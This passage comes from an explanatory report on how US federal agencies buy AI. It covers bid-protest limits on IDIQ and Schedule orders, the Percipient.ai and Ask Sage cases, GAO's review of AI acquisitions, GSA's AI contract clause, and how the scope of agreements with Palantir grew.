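| Civilian order of $10 million or less under an IDIQ contract | Only if it exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value |
| Defence order of $35 million or less under an IDIQ contract | The same |
| Larger order under an IDIQ contract | Yes, but a protest that relies on the order's size must go to GAO |
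| Order under the Schedule | Yes, at GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Change to an existing contract | Generally only if it takes the contract outside its original scope |

If the Benefits Office buys its $400,000 claims software through the Schedule, the three losing firms can protest, but if it orders the same software under its department's IDIQ contract, they cannot challenge the order outside the department. An official who wants to avoid a protest therefore has a reason to prefer the IDIQ contract, though it may be the sensible choice anyway.

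The bar on protests can't explain every order that vendors leave unchallenged. The State Department and DHS used the Schedule for their Palantir agreements, so a rival with a suitable Schedule contract could have protested either one.

### Percipient.ai and the vendor that did not bid

A long lawsuit over computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, tested how far these limits reach. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and other geographic data for the US military and intelligence services, sought bids for a project called SAFFIRE. It wanted a repository for storing and sharing data, and a computer vision system for its staff. In January 2021 it gave CACI, a large defence contractor, a single-award IDIQ contract along with the first order, for the computer vision system. Law360's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* puts the procurement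 at $376.4 million.

Percipient.ai, a California company that sold a computer vision product called Mirage, did not bid because it could not build the repository. It expected a chance to supply Mirage later, because federal law requires defence agencies to make their main contractors use commercial products where practicable. On larger contracts, the agency must also ensure that the contractor researches the market first.

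According to Percipient's Supreme Court filing by Clement, Hume and Kaplan (2025), *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, an NGA analyst had described SAFFIRE as "plug and play" and said the agency might integrate Mirage into it. After the award, Percipient demonstrated Mirage to CACI, which did not follow up. NGA then ran its own tests. Percipient says the tests confirmed that Mirage worked as described, but that NGA tested it only as a machine learning platform, not as a tool for analysts. NGA ended the evaluation, and CACI went on developing a new system. The courts assumed Percipient's account was true to decide whether it could sue, so nobody has established whether NGA broke the law.

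Percipient sued in January 2023 and faced two obstacles, the first of which was the 1994 bar. The trial judge initially let the case proceed, then decided that the bar covered it and dismissed it in May 2023. A panel of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, reversed the dismissal in June 2024. Its opinion, *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* (2024), rested on a narrow reason. Percipient objected to what NGA and CACI did, or failed to do, after NGA issued the order, not to the issuing of the order or its wording.

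The second obstacle was the definition of an interested party. The panel majority held that a company qualified if it offered a commercial product and would have had a substantial chance of selling it if the agency had obeyed the law. Judge Clevenger dissented. Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies "Interested Party" Status in Percipient.ai v. United States* describes his fear that thousands of subcontractors would bring claims and slow major programmes.

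In November 2024 the full Federal Circuit vacated the panel's opinion and agreed to reconsider only the second question. It ruled against Percipient by seven votes to four in *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* on 28 August 2025. Judge Hughes, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress had defined "interested party" in 1984 and used the phrase again in 1996, when it gave the Court of Federal Claims its current power over protests. He concluded that the phrase meant an actual or prospective bidder, whatever the complaint.

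Judge Stoll's dissent relied on the 1996 wording, which allows an interested party to object to a call for bids, to an award, or to any alleged violation of law "in connection with a procurement". In her view, a court has to ask what a company is interested in to decide whether it is an interested party. A vendor that loses a sale because the agency ignored the commercial products law has an interest in that violation, even if it never wanted the main contract.

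The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 12 January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*. The full appeals court had not ruled on the 1994 bar, and it had vacated the panel opinion that read the bar narrowly. Even a company that bid on the main contract might have its complaint barred if a judge connects the complaint with an order.

The majority had a practical point, because Percipient did not claim to have looked for a bidding partner, and companies with one specialized product often join larger bidders. Percipient could also have challenged the terms before the award, as Palantir did when it beat the Army in court. But a company founded after the agency set up the contract could have done neither. AI products appear and change within months, while an IDIQ contract can last for years. The duty to consider commercial products continues after the award,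 but the firms best placed to complain about a breach may never have had a reason, or a chance, to bid.

### The $1 agreements

On 15 August 2025, two weeks before the Percipient ruling, a smaller AI company tried the other route, at GAO. Ask Sage, which sells a generative AI service to government agencies, protested two of GSA's OneGov agreements that let agencies use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1 for a year. It soon announced a third protest, against Google's offer of its Gemini model for 47 cents, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

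Ask Sage argued that $1 was not a real commercial price and would leave agencies dependent on the vendors once the year ended. It also said the products lacked FedRAMP authorization, the government's security approval for cloud services, and did not meet the rules for handling controlled but unclassified information. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, pointed out that nobody knew the price for the second year or later, as reported in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*. He added that GSA had signed with a reseller, although the programme was meant to deal directly with the makers.

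GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December without examining any of this. Its two rulings, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) on ChatGPT and a companion decision on Claude, are almost identical. GSA had changed the price list in an existing Schedule contract rather than awarding a new one, and GAO treats such changes as contract administration, which it does not review. Carahsoft, the reseller that later won DHS's software agreement, held the contract.

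Ask Sage then argued that the change had expanded the contract beyond its scope, the usual exception. GAO did not decide this, because it found that Ask Sage was not an interested party. Ask Sage sold its own service through the same Carahsoft contract, as did more than 300 other companies. That made Ask Sage one of Carahsoft's suppliers, and a supplier generally can't challenge a change to the contract it sells through. Chaillan told Washington Technology that GSA was using "exploitative loopholes" to avoid proper competition (*GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, 2025).

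The outcome follows from GAO's settled rules and doesn't mean GAO approved the prices or the security arrangements. It also matters beyond the $1 offers because many AI developers sell to agencies through resellers. Under DHS's Carahsoft agreement, Carahsoft could protest a weak brand-name justification but has no reason to. Rival chatbot makers have the best reason to protest, but they generally couldn't because they are Carahsoft's suppliers.

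Protesting the agencies' individual orders would probably not have helped Ask Sage either. The $1 price it objected to puts an order far below the micro-purchase threshold, where officials do not have to compare vendors, so a rival cannot rely on the competition rule it would normally use.

The failed protests made some facts public. GSA had announced the offers as new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. GAO's rulings record that ChatGPT had been on Carahsoft's contract since June 2024 and Claude since July 2025, and that GSA made both offers by revising the price list. Ask Sage had to email GSA to find out which contract was involved.

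### How often protests succeed

In fiscal year 2025, GAO ruled on the merits of 380 cases and upheld 53 protests, or 14%. Over the five years to 2025, that rate ranged from 13% to 31%, peaking in 2023, the year of the CIO-SP4 protests. Vendors can also get relief when the agency agrees to act before GAO rules, so the share of cases that end in some relief is a better measure of a protest's effect. That share was 52% in 2025 and about half or slightly more in each of the previous four years.

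Vendors that protest therefore get most of their relief from agencies that change course before GAO rules. This is good for the vendor but bad for public oversight, because agencies don't have to report why they changed course, and GAO says they don't report it. An agency might be correcting a serious mistake or avoiding a lawsuit.

Vendors use their limited right to protest orders. About a fifth of the cases GAO closed in 2025, 359 of 1,737, fell under its jurisdiction over task orders. GAO doesn't give a separate success rate for these cases, so the figures can't show whether agencies make more mistakes on orders than on new contracts. They do show that vendors find plenty to dispute in the orders that Congress's 2008 exception reopened to protest. Some smaller orders plausibly have similar faults, though probably fewer vendors would pay to challenge them.

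Total filings at GAO have fallen 39% since 2016, according to JD Supra's *Client Alert*, while SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes an increase at the Court of Federal Claims.

### The cost of delay

The main argument for the bar is that protests delay purchases. A 100-day suspension would seriously interrupt a one-year AI trial, and the product might change before GAO ruled. Ask Sage's cases took 125 days because a government shutdown closed GAO for 43 of them. Vendors can also use protests tactically, for example when an incumbent gains a few more months of paid work while its replacement waits.

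Still, 100 days is short compared with the two years that Veterans Affairs officials said a new contract could take. The worst delay described so far, on CIO-SP4, came from disputes over places on the contract, which the 1994 bar does not cover. The bar may even make those disputes worse. A vendor that fails to get a place loses years of orders, and one that succeeds can't challenge most of the smaller orders it later loses, so vendors have reason to spend heavily on lawyers at the start.

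Lower thresholds would add many small disputes, and allowing every subcontractor to sue could add many more, as Judge Clevenger feared. A narrower change would let a supplier protest when an agency chooses between competing brands sold by one reseller. That would close the gap in the DHS agreement without letting every subcontractor challenge every contract. It would still cause some delay, and agencies would have to explain their brand choices more carefully.

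### Whose interests a protest protects

In 1956 the court that then heard these cases said that most purchasing laws existed for the public's benefit, so only the public, not a losing bidder, had cause to complain. It let the bidder in that case sue anyway, on the theory that the government had implicitly promised to consider every offer honestly. Today bidders have a well-developed right to protest, while members of the public have none. In 2001 the Federal Circuit used the bidder definition to hold that federal employees and their union could not challenge the outsourcing of the employees' work.

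A disabled person whose claim the Benefits Office's software moved to the back of the queue could not protest the purchase. Other laws might let the claimant appeal the decision on the claim, but the appeal would come after the harm and would not reopen the choice of software. A losing vendor might not raise the claimant's concerns, because it wants the sale and its own product may have the same weaknesses. The most common reasons for upholding protests in 2025 were unreasonable technical evaluations, unreasonable cost or price evaluations, and unreasonable rejections of an offer.

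Sometimes a vendor's interest matches the public's. Ask Sage raised security problems because they helped its case, but they would have mattered to anyone whose data an agency entered into the chatbot. ATP's protest was about money, but it also exposed a terminal that did not meet the Air Force's certification rule. In both cases the vendor relied on a requirement the government had already written.

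An agency can make protests more useful for AI by asking bidders for evidence of how their software performs. Suppose the Benefits Office asked every bidder for evidence that its software ranks claims equally well for people with different disabilities, then chose a company that supplied none. A losing firm could protest on that ground if the order went through the Schedule or exceeded $10 million. If the office had never asked for the evidence, the losing firm would have no broken requirement to cite, however badly the software treated claimants.

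## Contract terms and testing under an existing agreement

An official can test an AI system only if the contract allows it, just as a losing bidder can protest only if a requirement was broken. Under a framework agreement, the vendor accepts most of its duties when it signs, perhaps years before the agency chooses a system. The people who wrote those terms may not have considered whether an agency could test a model, learn of changes to it, or stop the vendor from training on the agency's data.

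### What an order inherits

An order is placed under an existing agreement and takes on its terms, which are the terms on which the vendors competed and set their prices. The official placing the order can fill in what the agreement leaves open, such as the delivery date and the description of the work. To change anything else, she needs the vendor's consent, and if another agency runs the agreement, she may also need that agency to act.

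The Benefits Office could still write a monthly accuracy test into its order under its department's "data analysis services" contract, if testing fits the contract's scope and a firm will quote for it. A ban on training AI on claimants' medical records might be harder to add, because it could take away rights that the firms already have under the contract.

An order for commercial software under a GSA Schedule contract usually carries both GSA's clauses and the vendor's own terms. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that Schedule contracts typically include the vendor's standard licence agreement. Some vendors show such terms on screen while the buyer installs the software. An agency's main protection against an unwelcome change to a chatbot may therefore be an agreement the vendor wrote for all its customers.

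### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's 2026 review offers the best evidence of how these terms work in practice. Its auditors studied four AI acquisitions at the Department of Defense, four at DHS, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read the 44 contracts and agreements for these acquisitions, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. The sample shows how problems arise but not how common they are.

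The clearest case is the disaster-planning tool that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, bought through the Schedule. Officials told GAO that they would miss key deadlines if they awarded a new contract for their specific requirements, so they used an existing one. But it limited the AI terms they could include, and they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve its planning features.

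The officials' choice was not necessarily a bad one, because communities may have been better off with an imperfectly tested drafting aid than with none. GAO does not report that the tool produced poor plans. DHS had retired it by February 2026, but GAO gives no reason, so the retirement is not evidence that the missing tests caused a failure. The case shows that officials who saw the need for testing could not get it under the contract they used.

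Another FEMA system used computer vision to estimate storm and flood damage from aerial images. Officials had not obtained certain data rights when they made the award, so they could not share the model's results with other federal and state agencies. They found that the model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. FEMA nevertheless extended its use for another 12 months without recording what it had told the vendor about accuracy. DHS has since retired this system as well.

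GSA had not requested the chatbot in its maintenance software, so it had no requirement from which to write accuracy standards or tests. GAO accepts that agencies get upgrades sooner when vendors offer them unprompted, but warns that without contract terms on AI, agencies also risk unexpected costs and "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

Maven, a military programme that searches imagery for potential targets, which people then assess, began without well-defined requirements because the Department of Defense wanted the technology quickly. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over the work, learned that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts had not defined. They are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. An agency that orders for five years under one agreement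 has fewer chances to correct such a mistake, because it writes new contracts less often.

GAO does not attribute Maven's problems to framework agreements either. The planning tool is the only one of these cases in which an existing contract prevented officials from adding a term they wanted.

### Why better terms are hard to write

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, reported the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, securing data and intellectual property rights, buying fast enough, defining requirements and terms, testing, and understanding prices. A new procurement would not remove most of these. Officials at Veterans Affairs were buying software much like the Benefits Office's, to help assess benefits claims. They struggled to set evaluation factors because they had too little technical expertise. They also found the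 department's standard AI contract language out of date and its security terms too weak to protect veterans' information.

Testing is difficult even when the contract allows it. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist because AI services vary so much. GSA tests the performance of leading models for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Those results could save other agencies work, but a general test would not have revealed FEMA's problem with dwellings. FEMA needed to test the model on the buildings and regions it would use the model for.

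Price terms can also cause problems. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicles at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually. For USAi, GSA sought to pay for use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it expected most to use the service lightly.

Maven officials awarded relatively small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. An existing multiple-award agreement can make this kind of testing easier, because an agency can try products through small orders and write better requirements into the next order. The Benefits Office's one-branch trial follows this pattern, as long as someone measures the results before the other branches sign up.

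### OMB's purchasing memorandum

OMB's main response to these problems is its memorandum of 3 April 2025, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Under the memorandum's requirements, as GAO describes them, agencies should bring together experts in fields such as security, privacy, civil rights and law before they buy. Contracts should include terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they should use test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data in actual use. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, adds safeguards for high-impact AI.

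OMB's memo M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow a solicitation issued from about the start of October 2025, and to renewal options that agencies exercise after that. An agency renewing a 2022 agreement for AI services should therefore bring it into line with the memo. It is less clear whether the memo covers an order placed between renewals, since officials could treat the order as either a new purchase or the use of an existing contract.

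OMB expects agencies to oversee systems in use "consistent with contract terms", which gives little help to an official whose contract terms limit that oversight. The memorandum does not bind vendors, so if an existing contract has no testing clause and the vendor will not accept one, the agency must find another contract or do without the system.

GAO's cases can't show whether the memorandum has helped, because the agencies had awarded all 44 contracts and agreements before OMB issued it. OMB gave agencies until 29 December 2025 to update their policies, and GAO found that four agencies were still not set up to collect lessons from earlier AI purchases.

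### GSA's AI clause

GSA has taken a more direct route by writing terms that vendors must accept. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, 552.239-7001, which Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, described as an attempt to set uniform AI rules across GSA contracts. GSA planned to add it through a Schedule "refresh", a periodic update of the terms for all Schedule vendors. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that this avoided the usual rulemaking process and left vendors two weeks to comment. GSA then extended the deadline to 3 April and dropped the clause from that refresh.

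Under the draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would own its data and any custom development, and vendors could not use either to train models for other customers. Vendors would have to use only American AI systems, and those systems could not refuse a request on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. This last term would have removed one outside limit on what an agency did with the software. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the draft also covered AI that contractors used in their work for the government.

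One paragraph of the March draft let an agency and a vendor agree, for a particular order, to "supplement or revise" the terms on data rights, privacy, portability and changes to the model. It did not let them change the terms on disclosure, government testing or suspension. FEMA could have used the paragraph to strengthen its data rights for one order, but an official in a hurry could have used it to weaken them.

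GSA released a second draft of the clause in June, with comments due by 3 August (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). This time it proposed the clause as a change to its own purchasing regulation, after industry complained that the first version was too broad (BDO, *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*). The new title referred to data within large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead of AI systems in general.

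GSA issued the current version as a class deviation at the end of September and made it mandatory for new solicitations from 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, FedScoop, 2026) compares this version with the June draft.

| | March draft | June draft | Class deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI that vendors supply or use in their work | LLMs | LLM products that the government buys and that handle its data |
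| Other companies involved | The vendor answers for every company whose AI it uses | Duties depend on a company's role, such as developer or operator | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspending the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Political neutrality | A list of "unbiased AI principles" | The principles, with a ban on partisan judgements | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

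Limiting the clause to LLMs leaves out much of the AI that agencies buy. GAO describes only four of the 13 acquisitions it reviewed as generative AI: the FEMA planning tool, the maintenance chatbot, USAi and an Air Force chatbot. The clause would probably not cover FEMA's damage assessments, Maven's image analysis or the face-matching software at airports. It would cover the Benefits Office's software if an LLM reads the claims, but not if an older kind of statistical model ranks them, although the effect on a claimant at the back of the queue would be the same.

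The GSA clause may not cover every LLM feature. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when an LLM is a material feature of the product, but not when the government does not require the LLM, use it, or let it process government data. A vendor could argue that a help chatbot is not a material feature of maintenance software, though employees who type building details into it might consider it one.

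### Notice, testing and suspension

Under the class deviation, a vendor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its work. This is useful because a vendor can alter an online model without the customer installing anything. But the vendor judges whether a change is material, and the notice can arrive after the change, so the Benefits Office could process a week of claims with a worse model before hearing about it.

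Notice is more useful when the agency can compare the old model with the new one. The March draft required vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version, and 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the final clause to private buyers because it still combines notice of changes, access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. An office with both models could run the same hundred past claims through each and see which claims moved down the queue.

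The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. The March draft required vendors to supply the tools for running the government's own tests on the live system, and it let the government keep its test data secret. Secrecy matters because a vendor that knows the questions can tune its model to answer them.

FEMA bought its planning tool through the Schedule, so a clause like this in the vendor's contract could have given officials the right to run their own tests. But they wanted the vendor to do the testing and use the results to improve the product, which requires a separate duty and probably more money. A right to test also does little for an agency that lacks experts to design the tests, and officials at all five agencies reported a shortage of them.

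The government's right to suspend a model became stronger during drafting. The June version let the government suspend a model until the vendor had satisfactorily dealt with performance issues. The current version lets it do so "at any time", so officials don't have to argue about whether the vendor has fixed the problem. In return, GSA capped vendors' liability for shutdown costs at 25% of the affected order when an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to meet its obligations. On the Benefits Office's $400,000 order, the cap would be $100,000.

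### Limits on government data

The current clause lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance see government data only as far as the contract requires. It also protects what GSA calls "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is planning. One question about office leases reveals little, but several hundred questions from one department about leases, redundancy pay and moving costs could show that it intends to close branches. GSA considers the records together as well as separately, so a vendor can't avoid the limit on the grounds that each one is harmless.

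The clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. This matters as much for a Schedule order as any single data rule, because it determines which of the two inherited sets of terms prevails. Vendors must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

The clause also accounts for resellers such as Carahsoft. The reseller must make best efforts to check the suppliers it chooses, and must pass the clause's duties on to those that do specified AI work on government data. It remains responsible for carrying out the clause, although it does not train the model or decide when to update it. If a developer is slow to report a change, the reseller that holds the agency's contract may not know about it either.

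### Contracts that already exist

The class deviation applies to new solicitations. For existing contracts, GSA leaves the decision to the contracting officer, under a general rule that its senior procurement executive set out in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). The officer may add the new terms "with appropriate consideration", which means the vendor must get something of value in exchange. If the officer has no money to offer and the vendor is content with the old terms, they may have little reason to reopen the contract.

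The deviation also applies only to GSA's own contracting offices. The Benefits Office's department signed its own IDIQ contract, so GSA's clause does not apply to orders under it unless the department adopts similar terms. The office could therefore have a right to suspend a chatbot bought under a GSA contract but no such right if it bought the same chatbot from the same firm under the department's contract.

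### One clause for every agency

The best argument for buying AI through shared agreements is that GSA does not have to persuade its Schedule vendors one at a time. When GSA wants to change the terms of the Schedule, it sends every holder the same "mass modification". Inside Government Contracts (2025), a legal blog, notes that this keeps terms consistent across contracts that vendors signed at different times. Vendors can refuse, but under GSA's *Administrative Notice for MAS Refresh 19 and Upcoming Mass Modification* (2023), those that did not accept within 90 days risked losing access to GSA's electronic tools or having their contracts cancelled.

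A mass modification can also affect agencies' existing agreements under the Schedule. Most changes in a June 2026 refresh applied to new orders, including orders under existing BPAs, according to iQuasar's *GSA Releases Advance Notice for MAS Refresh 32 and Upcoming Mass Modification* (2026). GSA planned to add the AI clause through another refresh on 6 November. If that refresh worked the same way, the clause would apply to a chatbot that DHS orders next year through its Carahsoft agreement, even though DHS signed that agreement months before the clause existed. Orders already under way would keep their old terms.

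Under separate contracts, each agency would have to draft its own clause and negotiate it with each vendor, using whatever expertise it had. Officials at the agencies in GAO's review said that vetted terms would help them, and those at Veterans Affairs wanted standard language for the whole government. The terms of a framework agreement can therefore provide a stronger check than those of a new procurement, if the agency that runs the agreement keeps them current. GSA had no standard clause for AI until late 2026.

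### Objections from vendors and scholars

Vendors objected to the terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products to agencies, warned in April that unnecessary burdens could drive firms out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". The objection is weaker for the largest developers, which were offering agencies chatbots for $1 or less, than for small firms without compliance staff.

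Complaints continued after the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that approach. GSA also relaxed the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data. This exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

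The principles came from a 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow them, so GSA could not simply ignore them. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted their removal from most of the clause with "Hallelujah". She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. She also welcomed the definition of government usage context, which resembles a test she had proposed in July, but thought much work remained on protecting data without harming the product or deterring vendors.

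Some advocates have reservations about the testing power. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, called the final clause a significant improvement but thought it left some room for an official to put political pressure on a vendor.

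A shared clause makes this concern more serious, because its vague phrases reach as many agencies as its good data rules. The class deviation also gives GSA unusual freedom to change the terms. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with public comment, for which it has set no date. In the meantime, GSA could drop the right to suspend a model as quickly as it strengthened that right.

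## How an agreement's scope and value change

Agreements can also grow after an agency signs them. Suppose the Benefits Office's one-branch trial goes well. Its department raises the ceiling on the data analysis contract from $50 million to $130 million. The office expands its $400,000 order to include a tool that flags possible fraud. The department's pensions office starts ordering the same software. Then the vendor releases an update that lets the software draft letters to claimants. Some of these changes don't need a contracting officer's approval.

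| Kind of growth | Who authorizes it | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|
| A higher ceiling | The contracting officer and the vendor sign a modification to the agreement | The modification and, for large defence contracts, a short public announcement |
| New work on an existing order | The contracting officer modifies the order | The modification, plus a sole-source justification if the work would otherwise need competition |
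| More offices ordering | Each office places its own order if the agreement allows it; if not, the agency widens the agreement or signs another | The new orders or the new agreement |
| New functions in an update | The vendor releases them, and the agency's technical staff may be able to switch them off | Usually nothing in the contract file |

### The scope test

Agencies must normally invite competition for new work, so they can't use an order or a modification to buy something that the original agreement did not cover. GAO considers an order out of scope if it is materially different from the original contract, as reasonably interpreted. It looks at how the agency ran the original procurement, at changes in the type of work, the period and the cost, and at whether the call for offers warned vendors that such orders might follow. The overall test is whether potential bidders should reasonably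 have anticipated the order. GAO makes the same comparison for modifications, as excerpts from its rulings in Wifcon's *FAR 6.001* show.

According to the legal guide *When is a Change Order Within the Scope of the Contract?*, the leading court case on this question is the Federal Circuit's *AT & T Communications, Inc. v. Wiltel, Inc.* (1993). GSA had a ten-year contract with AT&T for the federal government's telecommunications, and the two agreed to add a dedicated fibre-optic service. Rivals Wiltel and MCI protested, and a GSA appeals board sided with them. The court reversed the board, finding that AT&T's contract was comprehensive and that the new service did not need its own competition.

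GAO also generally treats an order under a broad technology contract as within scope if it finds a logical connection between the contract's scope of work and the services ordered. Anduril, a maker of autonomous military systems, objected when the Air Force used an existing contract to seek support for computing equipment in the field. GAO found that the contract reasonably covered the work. Anduril also complained that the terms restricted competition, but GAO could not hear that argument because the order was worth less than $25 million, the threshold for defence orders at the time.

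According to GAO, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) won a protest over a contract whose eight task areas included software design, systems integration and "special systems engineering requirements", a phrase that could cover a great deal. PubKGroup, a legal publisher, reports that in a protest over software installation for the Defense Logistics Agency, GAO held that the order was within scope and that the protester's objection to the agency's wider plan was premature. A vendor may therefore challenge a plan too early, then find that each order under it falls within the contract's scope.

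Vendors sometimes win protests that an agency has gone beyond a contract's scope. In *Sprint Communications Company* (1998), GAO upheld Sprint's protest after DISA modified an MCI contract to add transmission services that the original statement of work expressly excluded. In 2018, GAO also ruled that the Bureau of Land Management's orders for firefighting flights went beyond its existing contracts, as SmallGovCon reported.

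Contract descriptions of software rarely contain an exclusion like the one that helped Sprint. The State Department's 2025 Palantir agreement covers a platform that "integrates operational workflows, data, and ai-driven decision-making capabilities". A chatbot, a forecast of building repairs and a tool for screening job applicants would all fit that description, so a protester would struggle to show that the type of work had changed. The Army's agreement is for Palantir's "commercial solutions", which identifies a vendor instead of a task, so a product that Palantir first sells in 2031 could qualify.

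The test is also harder to apply to a sole-source agreement, because GAO asks what potential bidders would have anticipated and the agency considered only one bidder. An agency that wants a firmer limit can write an exclusion into the agreement. If the department's contract ruled out fraud detection, the Benefits Office would have to invite competition for its fraud tool or justify not doing so.

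### A higher ceiling for Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines Maven's image detections with other intelligence on one map, where commanders can choose targets and assign weapons to them. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, single-award IDIQ contract for the system with a $480 million ceiling. HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012* lists it as a sole-source contract that followed a prototype under an other transaction agreement. On 20 May 2025 the Army signed a modification that raised the ceiling by $795 million, or 166%, to $1.275 billion and left the end date in May 2029.

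Palantir executives had said the work would initially cover five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in a region or in a field such as transport. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reports that officials would not say which units would get the new licences. An Army official said the Army had raised the ceiling in anticipation of demand, adding, "No acquisition decisions have been made." The Army could therefore approve $795 million of possible orders before deciding who would use the software.

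HigherGov's record, last modified in September 2025, lists obligations of $292.7 million in one place and $328.9 million in another. Both figures are well below the original ceiling, which the Army had raised four months earlier, but the increase was in line with the pace of spending. At that pace, spending would have reached the original ceiling by about mid-2026, with almost three years left on the contract. Five years at the same pace would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.25 billion, close to the new ceiling.

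### ImmigrationOS and the 2022 order

In 2022 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) placed an order under Palantir's Schedule contract for work on the agency's case management system. The order was originally worth about $17 million. ICE then raised its value five times, including a $19 million increase in September 2023, according to a WIRED report reposted by wancore.fr.

On 11 April 2025 ICE added about $30 million for a new system called ImmigrationOS. According to ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the public notice of the change, the system would help officials choose whom to arrest first, track people who leave the country on their own, and manage cases from identification to removal. ICE wanted a prototype before 25 September.

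Software that helps select people for arrest differs in an important way from software that organizes existing cases. ICE could perhaps have argued that the two were logically connected and that the original order covered both. Instead it published a sole-source justification citing urgency, which suggests that it thought the addition needed an exception from competition. It published the justification six days after the modification, within the usual 14-day limit.

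In October 2025, *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (Jamison, 2025) reported a $29.9 million "task order" to keep the system running. The number in OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)* shows that this was actually the twelfth modification of the 2022 order. The order's original value and the three increases with known amounts total about $96 million, more than five times the original value. These are order values, and ICE may not have obligated all of the money.

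ICE could defend each step separately. It had a deadline in April, and by October it was deploying a system that needed licences and maintenance. But no rival could bid on a $96 million immigration platform, because in 2022 ICE was buying $17 million of case management work.

### More offices at the State Department

The State Department's Bureau of Medical Services signed a single-award blanket purchase agreement with Palantir on 29 September 2022. HigherGov's *19AQMM22A0249* lists a ceiling of $99.6 million and an ordering period that ends in March 2028. The agreement's title, "Enterprise Data Management Platform", is not specific to medicine. HigherGov gives two totals for the amount the department had obligated by October 2025, $69.0 million and $79.9 million. If the department exercised every option on its existing orders, their value would reach $95.0 million, almost the whole ceiling.

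Exactly three years after the medical bureau's agreement began, State's information technology bureau signed a department-wide one with a $410 million ceiling. HigherGov's *19AQMM25A1228* lists offices including building operations, the Center for Analytics and the Office of the Secretary. By 79% of the way through the first year's ordering period, State had obligated between $32.2 million and $35.4 million, about 8% of the ceiling. Its orders could reach $183.5 million if it exercises every option.

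The State Department could have tried to raise the ceiling on the medical bureau's older agreement and let other offices order under it. Because it signed a new BPA instead, it had to explain why only Palantir was suitable, in the justification that reported 42 industry responses. Outsiders can examine the reasoning in that document, despite its flaws, whereas the public announcement of Maven's $795 million increase was one paragraph long.

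### The Army's agreement with Palantir

On 31 July 2025 the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts, 15 prime and 60 related, into a single IDIQ contract lasting up to ten years (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army and other defence agencies can order up to $10 billion of Palantir's commercial products in that time. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039* lists the award as sole-source, with a limit of $1 billion per order.

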